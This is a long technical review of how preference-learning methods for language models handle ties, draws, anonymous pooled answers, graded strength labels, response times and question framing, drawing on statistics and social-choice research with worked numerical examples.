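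The number ν is at least 1. Swapping y and y′ gives the chance that y′ wins, and the remaining probability is the chance of a tie. If ν is 1, ties never happen and the formula is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. If ν is 3, two equally good options tie half the time. Conflict in Flanigan and Si's model has the same form, except that the limit rises with valence, so a difference large enough to settle a minor choice may be too small to settle an important one.

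Davidson's 1970 model adds ties to the Bradley-Terry model while preserving the ratio between the two options' chances of winning, which depends only on their scores. It makes the chance of a tie proportional to the square root of the product of those two chances. Ties therefore become rarer as the gap between the scores grows, but among the remaining answers each option has the same chance of winning as in the Bradley-Terry model.

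*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sets both models so that equally good options tie half the time. The predictions below use that setting and a score gap of 1.

| | Better option wins | Tie | Worse option wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao-Kupper | 47.5% | 41.5% | 10.9% |
| Davidson | 38.7% | 47.0% | 14.3% |

The choice between these models determines whether it is safe to discard ties. The next table shows the gap an ordinary Bradley-Terry learner would infer from unlimited answers if it either dropped the ties or made people settle them with a coin toss.

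| | True gap 1 | True gap 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Rao-Kupper, ties dropped | 1.47 | 5.05 |
| Rao-Kupper, ties settled by coin toss | 0.77 | 3.51 |
| Davidson, ties dropped | 1 | 4 |
| Davidson, ties settled by coin toss | 0.5 | 2 |

If Davidson is right, dropping ties leaves the gaps unchanged, and with this setting coin tosses halve every gap. Halving them all doesn't change which rule is best, so neither treatment would affect the decision. If Rao and Kupper are right, both treatments change the gaps unevenly. The larger gap is really 4 times the smaller one, but it appears 3.4 times as large when the learner drops the ties and 4.6 times as large when people toss a coin. That can affect the decision when a better output in one case means a worse output in another.

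### Ties in language-model training

In *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) applied the Rao-Kupper model to language models and proved that coin-toss answers to tied pairs shrink the learned gaps, as in the table above. The shrinkage has an upper limit (about 0.51 when ν is 3), so large gaps lose proportionally less than small ones.

They suspected that hidden ties were common because ten scoring models, trained on a public set of comparisons from Anthropic, gave nearly equal scores to both replies in many pairs. For example, a user asks for help planning an outdoor running routine. One reply asks what kind of running the user is interested in, and the other asks what kind of program the user is looking for. The dataset records one as chosen and the other as rejected, but the average score gap is 0.0027.

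Human comparisons that included ties were scarce, so Liu and colleagues used open language models to label the ties in their experiments. On these labels, training with the tie model worked better than ordinary training. This shows that the method can use labeled ties, but not that people's ties follow the Rao-Kupper formula. The proof assumes that people forced to settle a tie choose at random. If many of them have a leaning, as in the kidney survey, the gaps would shrink by less.

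Developers often avoid the problem by leaving out close pairs. Chen and colleagues note that the developers of Llama 3 discarded pairs with similar replies, while those of Qwen2 used a scoring model to select the best and worst of several replies. Chen and colleagues tested what happens when close pairs stay in. For a translation task, they generated 32 translations of each sentence and scored them automatically. The best and worst formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. They also tested summaries, using scores from an earlier round of training to identify ties.

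In one condition they labelled the slightly higher-scoring option in each tied pair as the winner and trained a model with ordinary DPO. Adding the tied pairs made the results worse on two translation tests and on summaries. Ordinary DPO trains the model to widen the gap between the two options in every pair, even when the gap is close to zero.

Chen and colleagues then built versions of DPO on the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models, which push the gap towards zero for a tied pair. These versions could include the tied pairs without the same loss in performance, and the trained models stayed closer to the starting model. This supports labelling ties as ties if they are in the data. It is weaker evidence for collecting more of them, since the main benefit was avoiding harm to performance. The ties also came from automatic scores, so they represent small differences in measured quality. A person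 could call a tie for a different reason, such as being torn between an accurate translation and an elegant one.

### What a draw means in chatbot comparisons

Public comparison sites collect many draws from real people. A visitor asks a question, reads replies from two anonymous models, and either picks the better one or declares a draw. The site uses these votes to rate the models. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied about 160,000 comparisons from three sets of Chatbot Arena votes, covering text, search and images. Between 30% and 40% were draws.

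Rating systems usually treat a draw as chess does, as a sign that the two players are equally strong. In the Elo system, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 0.76 on average, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. A draw is below that expected score, so the higher-rated player loses points to the lower-rated one.

Tang and colleagues went through the votes in order, predicting each result from the current ratings before updating them. They then repeated this without updating the ratings after draws. Accuracy improved under all four rating systems they tested, by 0.5% to 3% on average in relative terms, even though the systems still had to predict draws. With the Bradley-Terry system on search comparisons, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Skipping the same number of updates at random made almost no difference, so the improvement didn't come from using fewer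 votes.

To find out when draws happen, researchers had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 questions for difficulty and subjectivity on a scale from 0 to 5. Draws were 1.37 times as likely for the easiest questions and 1.35 times as likely for the most objective ones. If two models both name the capital of France correctly, a draw shows that the question was easy and reveals little about which model would do better on a harder one.

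The difference between two models' ratings, by contrast, hardly predicted draws. Only the 10% of comparisons with the largest differences had slightly fewer draws, at 0.89 to 0.96 times the usual rate. Tang and colleagues take this as evidence that draws don't indicate equal ability. But older statistical models of draws don't always predict a strong relationship either. If equally rated models draw 35% of the time, Davidson's model predicts that models whose ratings differ by 1 draw 32% of the time, or 0.92 times as often. At that difference, the stronger model wins 73% of the votes that aren't draws. A nearly constant draw rate could therefore still be consistent with Davidson's model if most differences are small.

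These results differ from Flanigan and Si's simulations, where dropping undecided answers was the worst option, because the learners have different information. The simulated learner has data on how the candidates differ on every feature, so it can infer what an undecided answer implies about the weights. A rating system of this kind has only one score per model and no information about the question, so it treats a draw on an easy question as evidence about the models. Ignoring draws is better than misinterpreting them in this way, but a system that took account of the question might do better still, and Tang and colleagues recommend building one.

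The relationship between the two language models may also matter. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) corrects predicted votes in Chatbot Arena for models that are related or similar, such as two releases from the same line, using separate terms for ties and for the odds of winning. The corrections improved predictions of held-out votes overall, and the improvement for votes between related models was 4 to 20 times as large. For unrelated models, predictions of later votes in the 2024 data became slightly worse. Davidson's model assumes that the odds of winning depend only on the two language models' scores. If those odds also depend on how similar the language models are, dropping ties won't be enough to make ordinary Bradley-Terry ratings correct.

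## What comparisons pooled from many people can show

Preference datasets usually mix answers from many people, often without recording who gave which answer. Suppose researchers ask the residents of two towns to choose between A and B. In the first town, each resident has a 60% chance of picking A. In the second, 60% of residents always pick A and 40% always pick B. If each resident answers once, A gets about 60% of the answers in both towns, no matter how many people take part. The 60% estimate for the younger patient in the kidney survey could come from either kind of population.

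A second, independent answer from each resident tells the towns apart.

| | Wavering town | Divided town |
|---|---|---|
| A both times | 36% | 60% |
| One of each | 48% | 0% |
| B both times | 16% | 40% |

If p is a resident's chance of picking A, one answer from each resident gives only the average of p, while the share of residents who pick A twice gives the average of p². Subtracting the square of the first average from the second gives the variance of p across residents. This is 0.36 − 0.36 = 0 in the wavering town and 0.60 − 0.36 = 0.24 in the divided one. The method works only if each resident's two answers are independent. If people in the wavering town remember their first answer and repeat it, 60% of them will pick A twice and the town will look divided.

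Even when each person answers the same question twice, some different populations still produce the same results. In one population, half the residents might pick A 80% of the time and the other half 40% of the time. In another, 20% might always pick A while everyone else picks it half the time. In both, A gets 60% of the answers and 40% of residents pick it twice. A third answer would distinguish these two populations, because 28.8% of residents would pick A all three times in the first and 30% in the second.

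### Recovering how weights vary between people

A researcher can learn more by varying the questions, even if each person answers only one or two. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) models each person's score for an option as a weighted sum of the option's features. Weights can be negative, and the squares of each person's weights sum to 1. The paper assumes that people answer without error and that the researcher can make the two options in a question differ by any combination of features.

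Under these assumptions, one answer per person is enough to determine the population's average weights. Suppose there are two features, and 60% of people have weights of 0.28 and 0.96, while the other 40% have weights of −0.96 and 0.28. If an option offers one more unit of feature 1 and is otherwise identical to its rival, 60% choose it. If it also has 0.3 less of feature 2, nobody chooses it. The other 40% choose it only when it has at least 3.43 more of feature 2. The majority's preference is therefore weak and the minority's is strong, and the researcher can see this from the pooled percentages without linking any two answers to the same person. The average weights are −0.216 and 0.688, so an extra unit of feature 1 lowers the average score even though most people want it.

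A researcher can estimate the average weights by drawing each question's direction at random, adding up the directions that people say yes to, and dividing by the total number of answers. With two features, multiplying the result by π gives the estimate. Halving the error takes about four times as many people.

The assumption about squared weights matters a lot. If the 40% cared ten times as much about both features, they would give the same answers, but the true average would be very different.

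One answer per person also can't show how spread out the weights are. Suppose half of a population wants more of feature 1, the other half wants less, and nobody cares about feature 2. Every question then splits the population 50–50. The same happens if people split evenly over feature 2 and don't care about feature 1. Two answers per person can distinguish these cases. The researcher can offer one more unit of feature 1, first with slightly more of feature 2 and then with slightly less. People who care only about feature 1 give the same answer both times, while people who care only about feature 2 change theirs.

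Statisticians describe a distribution by its *moments*. The first moment is the average, the second measures the spread, and later ones describe the shape in more detail.

| Answers per person | What Ge and colleagues show a researcher can recover |
|---|---|
| One | The average weights, but not the second moment |
| Two | All the moments, and so the whole distribution |
| k | The first k moments, with a better guarantee on the number of people needed |
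| One graded answer, where people say whether they prefer an option by more than a set amount | The whole distribution, for almost any set amount |

Recovering everything from two answers per person may take an enormous number of people. With ten features, the guarantee for the third moment includes a factor of 10², or 100, if each person gives three answers. If each person gives two, the factor is 11¹¹, or about 285 billion. These guarantees are upper limits on the number of people needed, so the actual number could be much smaller.

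The average weights are enough to find the output with the highest average score, but not to account for inequality between people. Suppose one output gives half the population a score of 10 and the other half 0, while another gives everyone 4. The first has the higher average, 5 to 4. A policymaker who subtracts half the standard deviation from each average would get 2.5 and 4, and choose the second. This requires the second moment, and so at least two ordinary answers or one graded answer per person. It may also require many more people, since the guarantee requires about 16 times as many people to halve the error.

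The same problem arises with *Nash welfare*, which averages the logarithms of people's scores and so gives more weight to gains for people with low scores. It also arises when a developer wants to offer several replies so that each person can use their favourite. The best set depends on which tastes occur together in the same person, and an average doesn't show that.

### Why the average is the target for a single model

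*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) divides the population into *user types*. People of the same type have the same scores, but scores can differ greatly between types. A developer who has to train one language model for everybody needs a way to combine them.

Adding a constant to all of one person's scores doesn't change their answers, which rules out some attractive methods of combining people's scores. Suppose type A scores two replies at 0 and 3, while type B scores them at 2 and 1. A developer who wants to help the worst-off type picks the second reply, because its lowest score is 1 and the first reply's is 0. If we add 5 to both of A's scores, A gives the same answers, but the lowest scores become 2 for the first reply and 1 for the second, so the developer picks the first. The second reply has the higher average in both cases.

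Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of the types' scores gives the same ranking for every set of scores that fits the comparisons. They choose the plain average because any other weights would count some people more than others, though they accept that a policymaker may have good reasons to give disadvantaged people more weight. The standard deviation in the previous example has the same weakness as the lowest score. Ge and colleagues can still use it because their model fixes everyone's zero point by giving an option with none of the features a score of 0 for every person.

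Averages also need a common unit. Shirali and colleagues supply one by assuming that everyone is equally consistent given the same score gap. If one group simply answers the survey more carefully, a learner that makes this assumption will infer stronger preferences for that group and give it more influence.

Even with this assumption, anonymous answers don't determine which output has the highest average. Suppose 80% of people have a gap of 1 in favour of A, and 20% have a gap of 6 in favour of B. Under Bradley-Terry with β at 1, A wins 58.5% of the comparisons, although the average gap is 0.4 in favour of B. A would win just as often if everyone had a gap of 0.34 in its favour. Shirali and colleagues prove that this problem arises with any continuous link function. Ge and colleagues avoid it by assuming a known feature structure and weights of equal length, so that answers to other questions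 reveal how strong each preference is.

With unlimited anonymous data, DPO ranks replies by their *Borda count*, the chance that a random person prefers the reply to a random alternative. Shirali and colleagues illustrate the consequences with three equally common types of people who score summaries of different lengths.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
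| Type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average but win 50.3% of comparisons against each of the other lengths. Two types slightly prefer medium to short, and their votes outweigh those of the one type that strongly prefers short. The same happens when medium is compared with long.

The Borda count also depends on which alternatives the researcher includes. In another of their examples, raising the share of a third reply from 2% to 4% of the alternatives reverses the order of the top two, even with unlimited data. They looked for the same effect in 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions, using political groups as the types and estimating scores from each group's answers. Changing how often each alternative appeared could alter the ranking in 306 questions and the top choice in 136. These counts are a rough guide to how often this would happen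 with real people, because the analysis treats everyone in a political group as alike.

### What a learner must know about the people answering

Even just recording which answers came from the same person helps correct an error in DPO. DPO treats the pooled choice share as if it came from one person with the average gap in value between the options. This is wrong when the gap differs between people, because the logistic curve that converts gaps into choice probabilities is not a straight line. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of answers from the same person to estimate the variance of the gaps, then correct for it.

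The correction is only approximate. In the example where B is better by 0.4 on average, ordinary DPO predicts that a population with this average would choose A 40% of the time. The correction raises this to 44%, but the true figure is 58.5%. The correction is too small because people with a gap of 6 almost always choose B, as they would with a gap of 10, so their answers don't show how far they are from everyone else. Estimating the variance from two answers per person gives about 1.5, but the true variance is 7.8. In a small simulation with three types, the correction did move the trained policy closer to the best one, and a stronger correction than the theory recommends worked even better.

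To reach the average exactly, Shirali and colleagues ask one person of every type about each pair and keep only the unanimous panels. Suppose there are five equally common types, four with a gap of 1 in favour of A and one with a gap of 6 in favour of B. The odds of a unanimous vote for A against a unanimous vote for B are

exp(1) × exp(1) × exp(1) × exp(1) × exp(−6) = exp(−2)

Dividing the log-odds of −2 by five, the number of types, gives −0.4, the true average gap. But only about 0.6% of panels would be unanimous, so the learner would discard more than 99% of its data. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any method of this kind that trains the model directly and reaches the right answer must discard every panel whose members disagree. The alternative is to fit a separate score model for each type and average the scores, which uses all the answers but takes more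 computation to train and more space to store.

They tested the unanimous method on Llama-3-8B, a language model, with three simulated types who preferred long, short or medium-length exchanges. A score model trained on unanimous labels agreed with the true average on 93.9% of test pairs, compared with 89.6% for one trained on anonymous labels. For models trained directly, the figures were 71.7% and 67.4%. But they kept drawing new answers for each pair until all three types agreed, so the unanimous method used many more answers to get its better results.

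### How far the chosen policy can fall short

If the learner can't be sure of finding the best average, it matters how much worse its choice can be. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this with *distortion*:

distortion = best achievable average utility / average utility of the learned policy

The distortion figures are for the worst case over all possible populations, with unlimited data. A distortion of 1 means nothing is lost, and a distortion of 2 means people could get only half of what was possible. The figures assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone's answers follow the Bradley-Terry model with the same β. When β is 5, someone who values one reply at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time.

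Suppose that about 20% of people value one reply, a, at 1 and all the others at 0, while everyone else values a at 0 and the others at 0.1. If β is 5 and the minority's exact share is set so that the two groups' choices balance, every reply wins half of its comparisons against every other. The average utility of a is 0.199, compared with 0.080 for each of the others. But if each person answers only one comparison, the data look the same whichever reply the minority favors. When there are many replies, a learner will therefore almost certainly pick a worse one and get about two fifths of the possible utility.

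From examples like this, Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

when each person answers once and there are enough replies. This is about 1.08 when β is 1, 2.53 when β is 5 and 5.00 when β is 10. More consistent people make the worst case worse, because they pick their favourite almost every time whether they prefer it slightly or strongly.

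*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains a language model to produce replies that a learned score model rates highly. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis. *Nash learning* looks for a mix of replies that no other allowed mix would beat in more than half of comparisons, and it doesn't use scores. Developers usually limit how far training can move a model from its starting point, and this limit makes a large difference to RLHF and DPO.

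| Method | Distortion without the limit, for large β | Distortion with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | Between about β and β²/4 | Can grow exponentially with β, or have no upper bound |
| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |

Nash learning achieves the best possible guarantee because its mix wins at least half of the comparisons against the mix with the highest average utility. If choice probabilities rose in a straight line with the gap in utility, its average utility would be just as high. But the logistic curve flattens as the gap grows, so the bound is the curve's slope at a gap of zero divided by its average slope from 0 to 1. With β at 5, the initial slope is 1.25 and the average slope is 0.493, which gives a bound of 2.53.

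RLHF goes wrong when people mostly compare replies that the trained model will rarely give. Suppose people almost always compare a or b with a third reply, c, which the starting model hardly ever produces. One person in 5,000 values b at 1 and both a and c at 0. Everyone else values c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0. With β at 10, the majority almost always picks c over both a and b, so its preference for a over b barely affects the results. The minority's votes are enough to give b a higher score than a. If training can't move the model far enough to give c often, RLHF favors b, although a's average utility is 500 times as high.

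A 2026 follow-up by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, traces the exponential loss to this mismatch. They study a version of RLHF that caps extreme scores. If the replies people compare come from the starting model's own distribution, distortion grows only in proportion to β, which is the best possible rate up to a constant factor. With a mismatch, distortion is roughly β multiplied by a measure of how far apart the two distributions are. A developer can therefore avoid the worst results by collecting comparisons between replies that the starting model gives.

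These bounds concern a single policy for everyone, but a chatbot may have some information about its users. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give a method that achieves the best worst-case guarantee for every group on a list at once, even if the groups overlap. It needs only one comparison from each person, plus their group memberships. Each group's benchmark is the best single mix of replies for that group. If group membership is unrelated to preferences, the worst case is no better than with a single policy. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite reply, and the model is allowed to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

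Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees. They trained it on one simulated comparison per person and measured utility using held-back ratings. The method's average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. Four coffees are a simple test, but the researchers could measure the loss directly because they had real ratings.

### Separating the answers of two people

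Sometimes a learner can work out each person's values without knowing who gave which answer. *Identifying two piecewise linear additive value functions from anonymous preference information* (Auriau, Belahcène and colleagues, 2026) proves this for two people who both answer every question. They answer *matching questions*, in which the person names the value that would make two options equally good. In one example, a car costs €30,000 and has a range of 200 km, and the researcher asks what price would make a car with a range of 400 km equally good. The answers are €34,000 and €43,000, but the researcher doesn't know who gave which.

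Each new question adds another pair of unlabelled answers, so ten questions could leave 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways of assigning them. Auriau and colleagues prevent this by linking each question to what they already know. Suppose earlier answers have shown that a traveller values a second 100 km of range twice as much as the first, while a commuter values it half as much. The two are asked what they would pay for the first 100 km, and the answers are €1,000 and €2,000. If €2,000 is the traveller's answer, their answers for the second 100 km must be €4,000 and €500. If it is the commuter's, they must be €2,000 and €1,000. The next pair of answers therefore shows which person gave which answer, provided that each person values every euro in this range equally. The researcher recovers two complete sets of values but does not learn which real person holds which, so "traveller" and "commuter" are only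 labels for the two sets.

The proof requires several conditions:

- there are exactly two people, and neither makes mistakes
- each person's total value is a sum of one term per attribute
- each term always rises as the attribute improves, along straight segments whose endpoints the researcher knows

Most preference datasets meet few of these conditions. They contain noisy forced choices from a changing group of people, and a forced choice gives far less information than an exact price. Auriau and colleagues leave the problem open for more than two people.

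### Disagreement between people and conflict within one person

A 50–50 split in pooled answers may mean that people disagree, or that each person is torn or indifferent. Asking each person the same question several times helps separate these explanations, but people who are torn may still answer consistently, for example by always following their top priority. The table shows four populations that all split evenly when each person answers once.

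| Population | Same answer twice | What people report if they can |
|---|---|---|
| Half clearly prefer A, half clearly prefer B | 100% | A preference |
| Everyone is torn and picks at random | 50% | Conflict |
| Everyone is indifferent and picks at random | 50% | Indifference |
| Everyone is torn, but half always settle on A and half on B | 100% | Conflict |

Repeated forced choices can't distinguish people who clearly disagree from people who are torn but settle the question the same way each time. They also can't show whether people choose randomly because they are conflicted or because they are indifferent. To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs repeated answers, reports of indecision, and a record of who gave each one. An anonymous count of "I'm torn" answers would show how common conflict is on a question, but not whether the same people are torn each time.

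The distinction also affects how a developer could respond to an even split. If people have clear but different preferences and the system knows who is using it, it can give each person the output they prefer. If each person is torn, giving people different outputs won't resolve the conflict.

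## Answers and questions that reveal more

Researchers can learn more from each person by recording more than which option they chose, or by adding details to the question that an ordinary comparison leaves out. More detailed answers mainly help measure how strong a preference is, but identifying a priority such as equality usually requires a more detailed question.

### Asking how much better

The obvious addition is to ask how strongly a person prefers one answer to the other. In HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two sets of human judgments about language-model replies, people label each pair from −3 (significantly worse) to +3 (significantly better). These labels can show a difference in strength between two preferences that nearly everyone shares. Someone can mark correct medical advice as significantly better than dangerous advice, and a correctly spelt reply as only slightly better than the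 same reply with a spelling mistake.

Developers have mostly turned such labels into numbers by rule of thumb. Llama 2's developers tried requiring an extra score gap of 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and none for "negligibly better". Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, object that no model of how people choose labels justifies these numbers. Their method estimates the boundaries between the labels instead.

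Their main method treats the person's impression of the score gap as the true gap plus logistic noise. The label depends on which two thresholds the impression falls between. If s is the true gap and σ is the logistic curve,

P(label) = σ(upper threshold − s) − σ(lower threshold − s)

With thresholds at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3, for example, a small gap and a large one produce very different labels.

| Label | Impression of the gap | True gap 1 | True gap 4 |
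|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | above 3 | 12% | 73% |
| +2 | 1.5 to 3 | 26% | 19% |
| +1 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 24% | 5% |
| 0 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 20% | 2% |
| −1, −2 or −3 | below −0.5 | 18% | 1% |

In a forced choice, the better reply would win 73% of the time with the small gap and 98% with the large one. If both gaps were equally likely beforehand, one forced choice would give the learner 0.11 bits of information about which gap was the real one, compared with 0.36 bits from one label.

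The learner fits the scores and thresholds together. If some set of scores matches every label in the data, doubling all the scores and thresholds always improves the fit, so the numbers grow without limit. Afsharrad and colleagues prevent this with a penalty on large thresholds. Their most successful version also makes the thresholds symmetric, so that "slightly better" and "slightly worse" cover gaps of the same size.

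They trained three language models on each of the two datasets and scored the results on two standard tests, for 12 comparisons. The symmetric version had the best overall score in seven, another of their methods in one, and the rules of thumb in the other four, so the advantage is far from uniform. On 448 pairs it had not seen, the model predicted the exact label 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. Models trained by the older methods, with thresholds added afterwards, reached at most 16.1% and 48.7%.

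Afsharrad and colleagues also compared the symmetric version with an ordinary Bradley-Terry model on one of the tests. The symmetric version made 282 mistakes, compared with 433 for the Bradley-Terry model, and its average score gap in favour of the wrong reply was 0.5, compared with 3.8. The smaller gap may partly reflect the penalty on thresholds, which also keeps the scores small. A gap of 0.5 on a compressed scale can be as serious as a larger gap on a wider scale.

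When the researchers shifted every training label by one level, the results hardly changed, because the thresholds could move to compensate. So it matters little if people are all equally generous with praise. But the method uses the same thresholds for everyone, so if one person says "significantly better" where another says "slightly better", it will treat a difference in vocabulary as a difference in values. The label 0 is also ambiguous, because people can use it when two replies are about equal or when they are unsure which is better.

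### Timing the answer

Recording how long people take to answer requires no extra effort from them, and it is useful because people usually answer faster when the options are further apart. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, cite evidence of this from judgments about which of two numbers is larger, choices between colours, and decisions about money now or later. They use this relationship to avoid assuming a noise curve.

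Without any assumption about the noise, you can't tell from a choice share which option someone prefers. Suppose someone's feelings about x and y vary from moment to moment. Six times out of ten, x seems better by 1, and four times out of ten, y seems better by 4. They pick x 60% of the time, but on average y seems better by 1 (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 4 = −1). An ordinary score model would wrongly rank x above y because x is chosen more often.

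Response times would distinguish this person from someone else who also chooses x 60 times out of 100, because this person's large gaps in favour of y would produce quick answers. The table compares the two.

| Time limit | First person: x | First person: y | Second person: x | Second person: y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 20 | 10 | 0 | 40 |
| 4 seconds | 45 | 25 | 0 | 40 |
| None | 60 | 40 | 60 | 40 |

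Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that a person likes x at least as much as y if, whatever the time limit, they have chosen x within it at least as often as y. In symbols, the condition is

F_y(t) ≤ (p / (1 − p)) × F_x(t) for every time t

where p is the chance of choosing x, and F_x(t) and F_y(t) are the shares of x answers and y answers that arrive by time t. The first person meets the condition. The second, whose feelings vary as described above, doesn't, so the researcher can't conclude that they prefer x.

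The proof works because the answers given within a time limit are those with gaps of at least a certain size. If x leads at every time limit, then gaps of at least any given size favour x at least as often as they favour y. The average gap therefore can't favour y. The researcher has to assume that larger gaps produce faster answers, but doesn't need to know how much faster.

Ranking the strengths of two preferences requires one more assumption, that the noise is symmetric. Suppose someone chooses z over x 80% of the time. The momentary gap is below zero in the 20% of choices that go to x, so by symmetry it is more than twice its average in another 20%. That second 20% is the fastest quarter of the z answers. The slowest time in that quarter is therefore how long the person takes when the gap is exactly twice its average.

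If the same person chooses z over y 60% of the time, the corresponding group is the fastest two thirds of the z answers, because 40 is two thirds of 60. The comparison with the shorter cut-off time has the larger average gap. Comparing ordinary averages of the times could give the wrong order. The cut-off method works even if some pairs are noisier than others, which a Bradley-Terry model doesn't allow for.

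Response times are most useful when preferences are strong. In the simplest *drift-diffusion model*, which psychologists use to describe quick decisions, evidence builds up unevenly until it reaches a limit for one option or the other. The gap in value between the options determines how fast the evidence drifts towards the better one. With the limits at 1 and −1 and one unit of noise, the model predicts the following.

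| Gap | Chance of picking the better option | Average time, compared with a tie |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.99 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |
| 6 | 99.999% | 0.17 |

A few hundred choices are too few to distinguish the two large gaps, but the average response time for one is half that for the other. With the two small gaps, the times are nearly identical and the choices are more informative. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) reports the same pattern. In its theory and experiments, response times added information about strong preferences. They added little about weak ones, but didn't make the results worse.

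Real decisions don't follow a drift-diffusion model exactly, so a learner should not depend on every detail of it. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) gives a training method in which small errors in the timing model don't bias the learned scores. *ResponseRank* doesn't estimate the full distribution of times, and notes that people infer how strongly others feel from how long they take, including in bargaining games. Response times may also be useful in surveys. *Who Likes It More?* (Alos Ferrer and Garagnani, 2025) uses them to infer group preferences and to indicate when a standard analysis may be inadequate.

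A slow answer doesn't always mean a small gap. A long medical reply takes longer to read than a short poem, so raw times are hard to compare across cases. People may also rush through a question because they don't care about it. For moral questions, conflict is a more serious problem. In Flanigan and Si's model, someone with totals of 0.6 and 0.4 has the same gap as someone with totals of 0.2 and 0, but the first person is torn and would probably take longer. If so, a learner that relied on times would estimate a smaller gap for the person with more at stake.

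### Asking which pair is easier

A question about two pairs can also reveal strength of preference. Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Comparisons*, show people two pairs of recordings of an automated agent at work. People first say which pair is easier to tell apart, then choose the better recording in that pair only. If the easier pair is the one where they have the stronger preference, the first answer shows which of the two preferences is stronger, and the second shows which recording that preference favors.

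This could distinguish the two developers who made identical choices even though one cared more about a medical question and the other about a poem. They might give different answers if asked which pair of replies is easier to choose between.

The person has to look at four options and gives two answers, which carry at most 2 bits in total. Two ordinary comparisons of the same four options can carry just as much, so the benefit comes from what the answers are about. The person also skips the harder choice, where a mistake is most likely. Feng and colleagues expect this to reduce mental effort, and report that their experiments show potential for faster learning, particularly in simulated control tasks where strength of preference matters.

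But a pair can be easy to compare even when the choice hardly matters, as with a correct reply and a misspelt copy of it. Asking "Which of these choices matters more to you?" would be closer to what the learner needs.

Labels, times and pairs of pairs can't reveal how much weight a person gives to a value that cancels out. If someone gives equality a weight of 0.9 and family 0.1, and equality cancels out, their gap in favour of the sister is 0.05, compared with 0.5 for someone who cares only about family. A label of "slightly better" doesn't distinguish the two people, because the learner doesn't know in advance how large a gap each calls slight. Dividing the gaps and the thresholds by ten, and multiplying β by ten, leaves the chance of every label unchanged, so a person who cares only about family but uses strong words sparingly could give the same labels. This change of scale also keeps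 the gaps in the same order, so pairs of pairs don't help. If the relationship between gaps and times is unknown, the times could be the same for both people too.

### Saying what happens in the other cases

A researcher can fix this by telling the person what the rule does elsewhere. In the example with two goods, instead of asking "Should a or b get the first good?", the researcher asks "Should a or b get the first good, given that b will get the second?" and then asks the same question with a getting the second.

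Flanigan and Si don't analyse questions of this kind, but the gaps in their example are enough to calculate the answers. Let w be the weight on equality and 1 − w the weight on family. Equality favours a by 1 if b gets the second good and opposes a by 1 if a gets it. Family favours a, the sister, by 0.5 either way. The net evidence for giving a the first good is therefore

if b gets the second good: w + 0.5(1 − w) = 0.5 + 0.5w

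if a gets the second good: −w + 0.5(1 − w) = 0.5 − 1.5w

| Weight on equality | Evidence for a if b gets the second good | Evidence for a if a gets the second good |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| 0.2 | +0.60 | +0.20 |
| 1/3 | +0.67 | 0 |
| 0.5 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| 0.9 | +0.95 | −0.85 |

The first expression is always positive. The second is negative exactly when w is above one third, so people who put more than a third of the weight on equality give the opposite answer. Above that same weight, one good each is better than two for the sister. Two answers would be enough to choose the best rule, even for a person who never makes a mistake.

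If answers are noisy, the learner can recover the weight w without knowing β. For example, a person might have a w of 0.9 and a β of 2. They give the first good to *a*, the sister, 87.0% of the time if *b* gets the second good, and 15.4% of the time if *a* gets it. The log-odds are 1.9 and −1.7. Their difference is 3.6, which equals 2βw, and their sum is 0.2, which equals β(1 − w). So βw is 1.8, nine times β(1 − w), which means equality must have nine times the weight of family. In an ordinary comparison, the same person would choose the sister 52.5% of the time, and the learner could not work out this ratio from their answers.

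The calculation assumes that people take the stated background into account. People who apply fairness only to the case in front of them might ignore it and give the good to whoever seems needier. Their answers would look like those of someone who gives equality little weight. A researcher could check for this by asking them, before they choose, to repeat what the other recipient gets.

The background is easy to describe with two goods, but in the kidney survey each of the 28 questions has 2²⁷ (about 134 million) possible backgrounds. Nobody can read even one in full and work out its consequences, so researchers have to summarise it. The right summary depends on the priority. It could be group totals for proportionality, or the counterpart's outcome for equal treatment. Lee and colleagues' food donation questions already included a little summarised background, because they listed how long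 ago each organisation had last received a donation.

A summary can also push people towards a priority. Telling someone that one district gets 70% of the food encourages them to think about shares, and omitting the figure discourages it. Researchers could randomly assign people to see different backgrounds, or none, and measure how much the answers change. They should also show each person different backgrounds, because a learner that gets only answers about what should change under current practice can overshoot.

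### Comparing whole rules

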